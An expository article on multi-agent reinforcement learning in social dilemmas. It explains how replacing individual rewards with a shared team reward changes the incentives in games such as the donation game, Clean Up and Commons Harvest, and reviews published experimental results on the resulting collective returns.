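# Shared team reward as a way to turn mixed-motive games into cooperative ones

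## Social dilemmas and the agents that learn in them

In a social dilemma, each participant gains by acting selfishly, yet all do better if all cooperate. In fishing, the usual example, a boat that takes more fish keeps the whole extra catch, while every boat bears the loss from a shrinking stock. Artificial agents face the same problem when several learn by trial and error in one environment, each from its own reward. They often settle into habits that leave all of them with very little. One remedy is to change the reward so that each agent learns partly or wholly from what the others earn.

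Multi-agent reinforcement learning studies such groups and classifies games by how the players' rewards relate. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes cooperative games, where all agents receive one common reward, from competitive games, where one agent's gain is another's loss. In mixed-motive games, which lie between the two, each agent has its own reward and the agents' interests only partly overlap. Social dilemmas are mixed-motive games, and a team reward would make them cooperative by giving every agent the sum or mean of all the agents' individual rewards.

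### The donation game

The smallest useful dilemma has two players who each choose once, at the same moment. Cooperating costs the actor c = 1 and gives the other player b = 3. Defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. A player's payoff is then:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | −1 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 0 |

Defecting gives a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does, so defection dominates. If both players defect, each gets 0, although each would have gotten 2 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

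*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses a standard test for dilemmas of this kind. The test compares four payoffs: R for mutual cooperation (2 here), P for mutual defection (0), S for the lone cooperator (−1) and T for the lone defector (3). Mutual cooperation must beat mutual defection (R > P), being exploited (R > S) and taking turns at exploiting each other (2R > T + S, here 4 > 2). Players must also have a reason to defect. Either exploiting a cooperator yields more than cooperating with it (T > R), which is called greed, or defecting against a defector yields more than cooperating with it (P > S), which is called fear.

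The donation game has both greed and fear, which makes it a Prisoner's Dilemma. Chicken has only greed, because a player facing a defector does better to cooperate. Stag Hunt has only fear: cooperating is the best reply to a partner who cooperates, but the partner might defect. Mutual cooperation is therefore already an equilibrium in Stag Hunt, so a remedy only has to help the players reach it.

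### From single choices to policies

The line of work on sequential social dilemmas starts with a 2017 paper by Leibo and colleagues. They argued that cooperation is a property of a policy, the rule by which an agent picks its actions from what it observes, and not of any one action. For example, a fishing crew defects by overfishing for months, and it can do so to a greater or lesser degree.

Leibo and colleagues tested the idea on two small grid games. In Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that takes the other out of play for a while; a policy that fires often counts as defection. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and both earn more if they are close together at the capture. They trained agents under many settings, sorted the resulting policies into cooperators and defectors, and played them against each other to fill in R, P, S and T. Both games produced Prisoner's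 Dilemmas, and Wolfpack also produced Chicken and Stag Hunt in some settings. Larger neural networks made agents defect more in Gathering, where the hard skill is aiming the beam, and less in Wolfpack, where the hard skill is hunting together. A payoff table cannot express that difference, because it leaves out how hard each policy is to learn.

The formal model behind these games is the Markov game. It has n agents and a set of states. At step t the game is in state sₜ, of which agent i sees only a part, its observation oᵢ. The agent draws an action aᵢ from its policy πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ), which gives the probability of each action after that observation. The state and the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ) fix the probabilities of the next state, and they also fix what each agent earns at that step, its individual reward rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ). Adding these up over an episode gives the agent's return, Rᵢ = Σₜ rᵢ(sₜ,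 aₜ), and adding the returns of all agents gives the collective return:

U = R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ

The donation game is a Markov game with one state and one step. U is only a total, so it is the same whether the agents split the apples evenly or one agent takes them all. Some researchers therefore also report a measure of equality.

### How the agents learn

In training, an agent usually maximises its discounted return, Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ), where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, the default used by Leibo and colleagues, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

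Most of the experiments in this literature use policy-gradient methods. The policy is a neural network with adjustable weights θ. The agent plays for a while, then shifts its weights so that actions which led to high returns become more probable and actions which led to low returns become less so. In the form that Du and colleagues give, the direction of the shift is

∇J(θ) = E[ Q(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s) ]

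where J is the expected return, Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect after taking action a in state s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in weights that makes action a more probable. Actor-critic methods add a second network that predicts returns, and they reinforce an action by how far its result exceeds the prediction, which makes learning less noisy. Two algorithms of this family recur below: A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) and PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which keeps each change of policy small.

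The simplest approach with several agents is independent learning, in which each agent runs such an algorithm on its own experience. Each agent treats its co-players as part of the environment and does not reason about how they learn. This environment keeps changing because the co-players are changing their policies too. The Q in the formula also counts only the agent's own reward, so if an agent's action later leaves a co-player with ten fewer apples, that loss is not included in the agent's gradient.

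### Dilemmas with many agents, and how to draw them

For more than two agents a payoff table becomes unwieldy. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, therefore base their definition on the Schelling diagram, a plot that takes its name from Thomas Schelling. Take one agent and let k be the number of its co-players who cooperate. Write C(k) for what the agent earns if it cooperates and D(k) for what it earns if it defects. A Markov game, together with one set of policies that count as cooperation and another that count as defection, is a sequential social dilemma when:

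- mutual cooperation beats mutual defection, C(n−1) > D(0);
- mutual cooperation beats being exploited, C(n−1) > C(0);
- defecting pays more than cooperating, D(k) > C(k), when few co-players cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or both.

The Schelling diagram plots C and D as two lines against k. An agent's better choice at a given k is the one whose line is higher. In the donation game k is 0 or 1. The C line runs from −1 to 2 and the D line from 0 to 3, so D is always higher and the agents drift to the left edge, where nobody cooperates. Each agent then gets 0 instead of the 2 it would get if everyone cooperated. In Chicken the D line is higher only on the right, and the group settles with some agents cooperating and some not. In Stag Hunt the D line is higher only on the left, so the group can end up at either edge, depending on where it starts.

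Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, set a stricter condition, requiring the collective return to rise whenever any single agent switches from defection to cooperation, whatever the others do. Externality Mushrooms, a game whose rules suggest a public-goods problem, failed this condition because the collective return in their tests was highest with one defector in the group.

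### Clean Up and Commons Harvest

Most of the evidence on shared reward comes from two games. Both have several versions, and the current ones derive from Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent test games. In both games, agents move around a grid, see only the part near them, and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat. Experiments now usually use seven agents, though Hughes and colleagues used five.

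In Clean Up, apples grow in an orchard while a separate river slowly fills with pollution. The apples grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier, and in the versions used by Hughes and colleagues and by Willis and colleagues, they stop growing once pollution covers 40% of the river. An agent can clean the river, but cleaning earns no reward and takes the agent away from the orchard, where the others are eating. In the version used by Hughes and colleagues, the river starts fully polluted, so no agent earns anything until at least one has cleaned. Willis and colleagues note that under the default settings, pollution builds up faster than a single agent can remove it, so one cleaner may not be enough.

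In Commons Harvest, apples grow in patches and the agents have nothing to clean. An empty spot refills with a probability that depends on how many apples remain nearby. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a faster reimplementation of the Melting Pot games, sets that probability at 0.025 per step with three or more apples nearby, 0.005 with two, 0.001 with one, and 0 with none. So a spot with at least three apples nearby refills after 40 steps on average, a spot with only one takes 1,000, and a patch stripped bare never recovers within the episode. The Open version has walls only around the edge of the map, while Closed splits the patches between two rooms.

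Clean Up is a public-goods dilemma, in which agents cooperate by doing work that benefits everyone, while Commons Harvest is a commons dilemma, in which they cooperate by limiting how much they harvest. In both games, defection brings an immediate reward and the damage comes later, which makes cooperation harder to learn for an agent that discounts future rewards.

Drawing a Schelling diagram for either game requires a workaround, because nobody can write down "the cooperative policy" for a grid world. Hughes and colleagues altered the game, for instance by removing some agents' ability to clean. Guo and colleagues trained cooperators on a team reward and defectors on individual reward, then mixed them. In Clean Up, they found an incentive to defect out of greed. Apples need at least three cooperators, but once enough agents are cleaning, another agent does better by staying in the orchard.

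Published Schelling diagrams of Commons Harvest disagree. Willis and colleagues found that defecting earns more reward however many co-players cooperate, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Guo and colleagues found only fear in the Open version, so an agent does better to cooperate when all its co-players do, as in a Stag Hunt. A fully cooperative group would always be at risk of unravelling under the first result but would hold together under the second. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that the two teams used different cooperators and defectors in different implementations of the game, since a Schelling diagram depends as much on the policies used to produce it as on the game.

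### What self-interested learners do

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, introduced the commons game behind Commons Harvest and studied how independent learners played it. A single agent on a small map learned to harvest sustainably, but groups did not. For about the first 900 episodes, the agents were clumsy and apples stayed plentiful. Then they became good at harvesting and stripped the map about halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random.

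Returns later recovered because the agents learned to use a beam that, in this version of the game, removes the agent it hits for 25 steps. They learned this as apples grew scarce, and the patches survived because fewer agents were in play at any moment. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents depleted the apples much more often.

Group size also matters. Willis and colleagues trained selfish PPO agents on Commons Harvest while adding players one at a time. All five training runs kept good outcomes with two to four players, but the harvest collapsed with five to seven. Their explanation is that whoever eats an apple gets all of it, while the harm from slower regrowth is spread over the whole group, so each agent's share of the damage shrinks as the group grows.

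In Clean Up, selfish agents that learn from scratch usually fail. The A3C agents of Hughes and colleagues did not reach a good outcome, and the individually rewarded PPO agents of Guo and colleagues cleaned a little but ended with a collective return of zero. Part of the failure comes from the difficulty of exploration rather than from free-riding. An agent that has not yet learned that cleaning leads to reward must clean for many steps, perhaps alongside others, before a single apple appears, and random exploration rarely produces that much cleaning.

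Willis and colleagues removed most of that obstacle by first teaching a single agent to clean and harvest, then copying its policy into a growing group in which each agent still learned only from its own reward. These selfish agents did clean. In one recorded run, three of them cleaned the river at the start of the episode, left for the orchard as soon as apples appeared, and returned only when pollution had stopped the growth. This failure is much milder than a return of zero, and it probably reflects the effect of the incentives alone more accurately. When a change of reward raises the harvest in Clean Up from nothing to a large amount, some of the gain may therefore come from agents discovering that cleaning works.

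## How a team reward changes the game

A team reward leaves the environment as it was. Apples grow at the same rate, cleaning takes the same time, and each agent still earns its individual reward. The change comes just before the agents learn. At each step the training program collects the individual rewards r₁, …, rₙ, adds them up, divides the total by n if the designer wants a mean, and gives every agent the same result:

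r_team = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

In a simulator, switching to a shared team reward takes one line of the environment's code, according to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026).

Suppose seven agents play Commons Harvest and one of them eats an apple. Under individual reward, the eater gets 1 and the others get 0. If each agent instead receives the mean reward, all seven get 1/7, so no agent has a reason to care who eats. If an agent's greed later leaves a co-player with ten fewer apples, the greedy agent's own return falls by 10/7, or about 1.4, whereas individual reward would not count that loss against it. Over a whole episode, every agent's return is U/n, the collective return U divided by the number of agents n.

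The sum and the mean produce the same preferences, because dividing every outcome by n doesn't change which is larger. With seven agents, though, the sum is seven times the mean, so plain policy-gradient updates are also seven times larger, as if the learning rate had been raised sevenfold. Many implementations rescale their training signal, which hides some of this difference. If each of the seven agents receives the mean, they receive U in total, so the mean only redistributes what the environment produced. Giving every agent the sum would take 7U, which is fine for a training signal but impossible with real apples, because there are only U of them to divide.

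A team reward changes whose rewards an agent counts, but not how heavily the agent discounts future rewards. For example, an act might lose the team one apple now and gain it two apples 100 steps later. The act raises the total apple count, but with γ = 0.99 the later apples are worth only 2 × 0.99^100 ≈ 0.73 apples now, so agents trained on a team reward still learn to avoid it.

Du and colleagues call the result a team Markov game. Garrido-Merchán points out that a common reward allows for a best joint policy, while separate rewards allow only for equilibria. The agents still decide separately, though, each using only its own observations. In Garrido-Merchán's example, two rescuers look for a victim behind one of two doors, each with a private signal that is right 80% of the time. They score 10 if both enter the right door, lose 10 if both enter the wrong one, and incur a penalty if they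 split up. A planner who saw both signals would average 6. With a penalty of 2, the rescuers do best to follow their own signals, and they average 5.36. With a penalty of 20, they do best to ignore their signals and always enter the same door, and they average 0.

### The donation game under a team reward

In the donation game, each act of cooperation costs 1 and gives 3, so it adds 2 to the total and 1 to the mean. With the mean as team reward, both players receive the number in the cell:

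| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | 1 |
| **Defect** | 1 | 0 |

The team reward changes the payoffs only when one player cooperates and the other defects. The cooperator used to get −1 and the defector 3, and now each gets 1. As a result, cooperating now raises a player's payoff by 1, whatever the other player does, instead of lowering it by 1.

### When a team reward makes cooperation dominant

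The same reversal happens in any game where every act of cooperation raises the total. Write a₋ᵢ for the choices of agent i's co-players. The proof takes one line:

U(C, a₋ᵢ) > U(D, a₋ᵢ) for every a₋ᵢ, so U(C, a₋ᵢ)/n > U(D, a₋ᵢ)/n for every a₋ᵢ.

The right-hand inequality means that agent i gets a higher team reward by cooperating, whatever the others do. Cooperating is therefore its dominant choice, and it doesn't need to predict what its co-players will do.

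Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) build the condition into their definition of a one-shot social dilemma, as their 2025 paper does for Markov games, and they call a dilemma resolved only when the choices that maximise the total are dominant. In both papers the team reward is the end point of reward exchange, where each agent keeps 1/n of its own reward and receives 1/n of everyone else's. (Less sharing is often enough.)

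Conversely, if cooperation is dominant under a team reward, then every act of cooperation raises the total. So we can learn little from the algebra alone, and have to check whether a given game meets this condition.

For two players, the condition is 2R > T + S > 2P. The total must fall when one player defects and fall again when the other does too. The usual test for a dilemma, which Leibo and colleagues applied to Gathering and Wolfpack, includes 2R > T + S but not T + S > 2P, so a Prisoner's Dilemma can pass the test and fail the condition. With R = 3, P = 1, T = 4 and S = −3, the total is 6 if both players cooperate, 1 if only one does and 2 if both defect. Under a team reward, a player facing a defector would therefore do better to defect as well.

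### A cleaning game that keeps a bad equilibrium

The gap matters most where a task needs several contributors. Imagine three agents beside a polluted river. Cleaning costs the cleaner 1. Everyone, cleaner or not, receives 0 if nobody cleans, still 0 if one agent cleans, 0.8 if two do and 1.6 if all three do. The table gives an agent's payoff under individual reward and under a team reward, here the sum:

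| Co-players who clean | Individual reward: clean | Individual reward: stay idle | Team reward: clean | Team reward: stay idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.4 |

Under individual reward, staying idle gives a player a higher reward than cleaning in every row, so idleness strictly dominates and everyone gets 0. If all three cleaned, each would get 0.6. The game is therefore a social dilemma by the Schelling-diagram definition of Hughes and colleagues.

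The total payoffs with zero, one, two and three cleaners are 0, −1, 0.4 and 1.8. Under a team reward, "all clean" is an equilibrium because an agent that stops cleaning lowers the total from 1.8 to 0.4. "Nobody cleans" is also an equilibrium because an agent that starts cleaning alone lowers the total from 0 to −1, and its own reward falls with it. The team reward removes the incentive to stop cleaning when the others clean (greed) but leaves the incentive not to clean when the others don't (fear), as in a Stag Hunt.

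Whether this counts as success depends on the standard. Willis and colleagues use a stricter standard than Apt and Schäfer, who require only that some outcome with the highest total be an equilibrium. Under a team reward, the cleaning game meets only the looser standard. The stricter standard seems more useful for agents that learn by trial and error, because the looser one does not ensure that they will reach the good equilibrium.

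Whether the agents learn to clean depends on how often they clean at the start. Suppose each agent cleans with probability p. One more cleaner adds 1.4 to the total if at least one of its two co-players is cleaning, and subtracts 1 if neither is, which happens with probability (1 − p)². Cleaning therefore raises the expected total when 1.4 × [1 − (1 − p)²] > (1 − p)², or when p is above about 0.24. Agents that start by cleaning half the time will learn to clean, but agents that start with selfish habits and clean one time in ten will learn to stop, even though they share one reward and have no conflict of interest.

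Research on policy gradients supports this. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) notes that a proof of convergence near a stable equilibrium doesn't establish which equilibrium the agents will reach. In its Stag Hunt experiments, agents reached the cooperative equilibrium more often when their updates accounted for how their partners learn. *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (2025) reports that in most of the cooperative games it considers, the expected gradient at the start of training points away from the best outcome, because agents acting at random rarely all cooperate at once.

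The condition can also fail when the last player to cooperate lowers the total. Willis and colleagues built a three-player game where this happens, Too Many Cooks in Prison, and suggest reading it as tax compliance under a government that wastes money once it has too much. The total is 6 with three cooperators, 7 with two, 5 with one and 0 with none, so the best outcome has exactly one defector. Any of the three players could be that defector, and under a team reward they all value the three possible outcomes equally. They still have to settle who defects, and no arrangement that treats the players alike can determine this. Externality Mushrooms, the game whose best tested outcome had one defector, probably has the same problem.

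Learners can often break such ties. In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) ran pairs of agents on a game that rewards both with 10 if their choices match and 0 if they do not. The pairs coordinated quickly, reaching each of the two matching outcomes in about half of 100 trials. But the agreement holds only within a pair. Garrido-Merchán points out that if two training runs settle on different conventions, each pair scores perfectly, but a pair made up of one agent from each run scores zero.

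### Why learners can settle on the worse equilibrium

Coordination is easier when the equilibria are equally good. Claus and Boutilier also studied common-reward games in which one equilibrium is clearly better than another, and found that agents often settle on the worse one.

They compared two kinds of learner. An independent learner keeps an estimate Q(a) of what its own action a is worth and, after receiving reward r, shifts the estimate toward it:

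Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a))

where α is the learning rate. The estimate is thus a running average over whatever the partner happened to be doing. An agent tends to pick the action with the highest estimate, but it also tries others, and it experiments less as time goes on.

Their climbing game shows the trouble. Agent A picks a row, agent B picks a column, and both receive the number in the cell:

| | b₀ | b₁ | b₂ |
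|---|---|---|---|
| **a₀** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **a₁** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **a₂** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The best outcome is 11, but early in training each agent's partner acts more or less at random. Against a random partner, a₀ averages (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.3, a₁ averages −7.7, and a₂ averages 3.7. The safe column b₂ likewise looks best to B, so the agents begin at (a₂, b₂) and receive 5. With A settled on a₂, B learns that b₁ gives 6 and switches to it. With B settled on b₁, A learns that a₁ gives 7 and switches too. The agents then stay at (a₁, b₁), because reaching 11 would require A to switch to a₀ and B to b₀ at the same moment. If only one of them does, both receive −30.

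Claus and Boutilier argue that this kind of learning converges with near certainty to an equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one, if the agents keep sampling every action but experiment less over time. The decline in experimentation lets the agents settle, but it also makes them increasingly unlikely to switch at the same time.

Claus and Boutilier also tested joint action learners, which see their partner's actions and learn a value for every combination of the two players' actions. This extra information helped only slightly, because the learners still judged each of their own actions by what the partner had done so far.

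A larger penalty makes the trap stronger. In a second game, the penalty game, two cells give a reward of 10, a safe cell gives 2, and a failed attempt at a 10 can bring a penalty k. Against a random partner, each ambitious action averages (10 + k)/3 and the safe one averages 2/3, so the safe action has the higher average once k falls below −8. Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, ran nine modern algorithms on both games in episodes of 25 steps. With k = 0, all nine earned about 250, the maximum. With k = −25 or lower, all nine earned about 50, which is the safe 2 at every step. In the climbing game, where 275 was possible, they averaged between 170 and 195.

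Several of those algorithms use a centralised critic, a network that predicts returns from information about the whole group during training. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this does not help in the climbing game because the tested version produces, in expectation, the same policy gradient as fully independent learning. In 50 runs per method, the methods with a centralised critic and those with independent learning both converged to the safe action pair.

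Researchers call the pattern relative overgeneralisation. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines it as agents being drawn to a worse equilibrium because its actions earn a higher average reward against an arbitrary partner. Larger groups can make it worse. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extends the climbing game to n agents with three actions each. Everyone receives n if all choose the ambitious action, 0 if only some do, and n/2 if none do. If the other agents choose at random, a safe action's average reward is 2ⁿ⁻² times that of the ambitious one. The averages are equal with two agents, but the safe action earns twice as much with three and 16 times as much with six.

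Since the agents in these games share a reward, their failures must come from how they learn, and a different learning rule can fix them. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) describes a version of PPO that gives less weight to bad results that a partner's mistake might explain. It reached the maximum in the climbing game and at every penalty level in the penalty game, while the algorithms it was compared with mostly did not. But optimism can also cause failures. Claus and Boutilier had already found that their purely optimistic agents did poorly in the penalty game, because there were two ways to earn 10 and each agent assumed that the other would match its choice. Agents that weighted their optimism by the partner's past behaviour converged to a 10 every time.

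These matrices are deliberately difficult, and common-reward tasks are often much easier. Papoudakis and colleagues also tested Level-Based Foraging, a grid game in which an agent that tries to lift a heavy item alone simply fails. In a small two-agent version that required both agents for every item, six of the nine algorithms earned a perfect score. Clean Up is probably closer to this than to the climbing game. When one agent cleans alone, its team loses only the apples that agent would have picked, and beside a fully polluted river there are none to pick. At that bad equilibrium, the first agent to start cleaning doesn't lower the team's reward, but it doesn't raise it until enough others join in.

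### What a team reward presupposes

Computing a team reward requires knowing what each agent earned. In a simulator, the training program already has these numbers. When agents have different owners, rewards may be private, and an agent that reports its own reward might have reason to misreport it. Du and colleagues mention a variant in which agents keep their reward functions private and still work toward the highest average reward, but the agents must communicate during learning.

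The rewards must also be in the same units. Adding a constant to all rewards, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the players' incentives, but rescaling only one agent's rewards can. Tripling player 1's payoffs in the donation game means that its cooperation lowers its own payoff by 3 and raises player 2's by 3, so the total no longer depends on what player 1 does. Quadrupling them makes defection dominant for player 1 under a team reward. Willis and colleagues use a similar example, Scaled-PD, and say that rewards must be in a common currency that all players value equally. Rewards counted in apples in a grid world meet this requirement by construction, but it is less clear whether the rewards of people or firms ever do.

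Even with common units, the sum is only one way to combine rewards. A designer who cared most about the worst-off agent could give every agent the lowest individual reward instead. In the donation game, both players would then receive 2 for mutual cooperation, −1 if only one cooperates and 0 for mutual defection. Mutual defection would be an equilibrium again, so the dominance result holds for the sum and the mean but not for every common reward.

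Finally, the arrangement has to bind every player. If one player in the donation game learns from the team reward and the other from its own, the first cooperates and the second defects, for payoffs of −1 and 3. A designer who trains all the agents can prevent this. Independent parties need a commitment they cannot secretly abandon. Willis and colleagues suggest legal contracts, smart contracts (code that makes a payment when set conditions are met) or programs that inspect one another before they play.

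## How much collective return rises under a team reward

SocialJax contains the broadest direct comparison of individual and team reward. Guo and colleagues trained PPO agents in nine games, once on individual reward and once on team reward, and measured the collective return after training. In Clean Up, the agents trained for 300 million steps in 1,000-step episodes.

Four of the nine games are Clean Up and three maps of Commons Harvest. The third map, Partnership, resembles Closed, except that each room has two entrances, so it takes two agents to guard one. The other five games work as follows:

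- In Coins, two players collect coins of two colours, one colour for each player. Any coin earns its collector 1, but a player loses 2 whenever the other takes a coin of its colour.
- In Coop Mining, an agent can mine iron alone for a reward of 1. Gold pays 8 to each miner, but only if two to four agents mine the same piece within three steps.
- In Mushrooms, some mushrooms reward the agent that eats them and others reward its co-players.
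- In Gift Refinement, agents collect tokens worth 1 each. A token turns into three when its holder gives it to another agent, and this can happen twice.
- In Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena, agents gather "cooperate" and "defect" tokens and then meet in pairs. If both carry only "cooperate" tokens, each gets 3; if both carry only "defect" tokens, each gets 1; and if they differ, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator −1. Mixed collections give payoffs in between.

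The table gives the mean collective return, plus or minus one standard deviation:

| Game | Individual reward | Team reward | Team ÷ individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 ± 5 | 164 ± 0 | 4.2 |
| Commons Harvest: Open | 67 ± 0 | 420 ± 35 | 6.3 |
| Commons Harvest: Closed | 71 ± 1 | 338 ± 29 | 4.8 |
| Commons Harvest: Partnership | 69 ± 0 | 342 ± 17 | 5.0 |
| Clean Up | 0 ± 0 | 970 ± 90 | undefined |
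| Coop Mining | 446 ± 49 | 726 ± 9 | 1.6 |
| Mushrooms | 232 ± 5 | 398 ± 1 | 1.7 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 ± 0 | 505 ± 18 | 4.8 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 144 ± 40 | 227 ± 17 | 1.6 |

The team reward gave the higher collective return in every game. In all of them except Arena, the gap is more than five times the larger of the two standard deviations, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But Guo and colleagues don't state how many training runs they used to calculate the standard deviations, and their published settings for Clean Up list only one random seed.

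Coop Mining probably gains little because its selfish agents already have a reason to cooperate. A miner who finds a partner receives 8 instead of 1. In Arena, two full cooperators who meet receive three times the combined reward of two full defectors. But the team reward raised returns by a factor of only 1.6, and the number of "cooperate" tokens collected rose only from 59 to 74, so the selfish agents were apparently not pure defectors.

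### What the agents did differently

Guo and colleagues also measured cooperative behaviour in each game. The measure is most informative in Coins, where it counts the coins that players take of their own colour: 101 under individual reward and 164 under the team reward. A coin of the wrong colour gives the collector 1 and costs the other player 2, so it lowers the collective return by 1. If the return of 39 under individual reward and the count of 101 come from the same runs, the selfish players also took about 62 coins of the wrong colour. Their total was then about 163 coins, almost exactly as many as under the team reward, so the difference in return came from whose coins the players took.

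Under a team reward, the measure of cleaned river tiles in Clean Up rose from 9 to 110. In Gift Refinement, selfish agents almost never passed tokens on (0.03, compared with 28 under a team reward).

For Commons Harvest, the measure is the number of apples left on the map. Selfish agents left one or two, and agents on a team reward left between 17 and 24. But leaving more apples is only useful if somebody eventually eats the extra ones that grow. Guo and colleagues also tested social value orientation, a scheme that penalises an agent when the balance between its own reward and its co-players' average departs from a target angle. At 90°, the target is for the co-players to get everything. Agents trained this way left more apples than those on a team reward, yet earned less on all three maps:

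| Map | Apples left, team reward | Return, team reward | Apples left, 90° target | Return, 90° target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 23.7 | 420 | 37.7 | 255 |
| Closed | 17.6 | 338 | 22.7 | 310 |
| Partnership | 17.8 | 342 | 25.1 | 234 |

Guo and colleagues explain that such agents may leave apples for others to pick, so the group harvests less efficiently. Agents that never ate would leave the most apples and earn nothing. The measure therefore distinguishes restraint from greed when few apples remain, but past some point a higher number means the group is leaving too many apples unpicked.

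In Clean Up, more cleaning also stops raising the return once the river is clean enough. After that, the return depends on how well the agents pick apples. Agents that shared only part of their reward earned 1,780, while agents on a full team reward earned 970, though both groups cleaned about the same amount.

### What weakens the comparison

In Clean Up, the team reward took seven agents from no apples to about 139 each per episode. This absolute gain is more useful than a percentage, which can't be calculated from a baseline of zero. A baseline slightly above zero would also give unhelpful ratios. Agents in Clean Up earned 0.02 with a target angle of 0° and three times as much, 0.06, with 22.5°, although the group was getting practically no apples in either case. With 90° they earned 1,411, about 70,000 times as much as with 0°.

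The size of the rise also depends on which selfish agents are used as the baseline. An agent with a target of 0° loses reward whenever its co-players earn something, so it is closer to spiteful than to indifferent. In Mushrooms, these agents earned 6, whereas agents that maximised their own reward earned 232. Agents with a team reward earned 398, which is 67 times the first figure but only 1.7 times the second. Individual reward is the fairer baseline because it is what the agents would have without any intervention.

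The main SocialJax runs also used parameter sharing, meaning that all agents in a game run copies of one neural network, which is trained on every agent's experience. This does not turn individual reward into a team reward. If one agent profits by eating the last apple in a patch, the update makes every agent more likely to do the same, and the harm to the others still does not count against that action. Parameter sharing does make it harder for agents to specialise, because two agents behave differently only when they observe different things. It may also make the team reward look more effective than it would with separate networks, because no agent can become idle on its own. An update that makes one agent idle makes all of them idler, so the return falls more noticeably.

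Guo and colleagues checked part of this by training agents with separate networks, and the learning curves were essentially identical. Willis and colleagues used separate networks throughout, and their agents developed distinct roles. In a recorded Clean Up run after training with shared reward, one agent cleaned full-time, ate no apples, and received a share of what its co-players harvested.

### A comparison across many algorithms

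SocialJax's figures come from one learning algorithm. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) compares 16 algorithms across 20 games, many modelled on business partnerships or teamwork. In each game, agents choose how much to cooperate on a continuous scale. The algorithms learned from three rewards: each agent's own payoff, its own payoff plus a weighted amount of its co-players' payoffs, and a team reward equal to the mean payoff of all agents.

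The reward affected which algorithms did best. In a game based on Apple's App Store, the best independent learner earned 8.1% more than the best centrally trained method when agents learned from their own payoffs, but 3.5% less under the team reward. (One passage in the paper reverses the order for own payoffs, but the paper's table and figure both show the order given here.) The leading type of algorithm changed between the own-payoff and weighted rewards in 11 of the 20 games. The gain that Guo and colleagues measured with PPO may therefore differ in size for other algorithms.

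Pant and Yu don't provide a clean estimate of the gain in collective return. They report that the weighted payoffs account for a median of 24% to 60% of an algorithm's return, depending on the type of game. Their formula appears to compare returns measured in two different rewards, and the weighted reward is larger even if nobody changes behaviour. Suppose n agents all earn the same payoff, and each adds its n − 1 co-players' payoffs to its own with weight D. The share of the reward that comes from co-players is then:

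(n − 1)D / (1 + (n − 1)D)

With four agents and D = 0.5, this share is 60%, even though the agents' behavior hasn't changed. With D = 1, it is 1 − 1/n, which roughly matches the growth with group size that Pant and Yu report in their collective-action games. Much of the reported effect could therefore come from how rewards are counted. To measure a real gain, researchers have to train agents on different rewards but score them all on the same one, as the SocialJax comparison does with collective return.

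The team reward does not seem to have caused the training failures that Pant and Yu recorded. In a game modelled on the Apache open-source project, three related algorithms broke down and produced undefined values in all 39 runs on the team reward, whereas 35 of 39 runs on own payoffs finished normally. In a follow-up experiment with shorter runs, however, all 135 broke down at the same early step, whichever reward they used. Pant and Yu explain that the longer runs began updating later, which gave some of the own-payoff runs time to escape an instability that was already there. Other algorithms trained normally in this game on all three rewards.

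### Better than selfish play, worse than one agent alone

A group can gain a lot over selfish play and still fall far short of the best possible result. In Commons Harvest, Willis and colleagues found that seven agents on a team reward collected fewer apples in total than one agent alone on the map. They note that all seven would have been better off if one had followed the lone agent's policy while the others stood idle in an empty corner.

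In principle, seven agents can always match the return of one, because six of them can do nothing. Willis and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the difficulty of coordinating when agents learn independently. In this game, one agent can undo the restraint of all the others by mistakenly eating the last apple in a patch. Suppose each agent mistakenly strips a given patch in 5% of episodes. The patch survives in 95% of episodes with one agent, but in only about 70% (0.95⁷) with seven agents whose mistakes are independent. A team reward gives every agent a reason to avoid the mistake, but the agents still can't be sure what the others are about to do.

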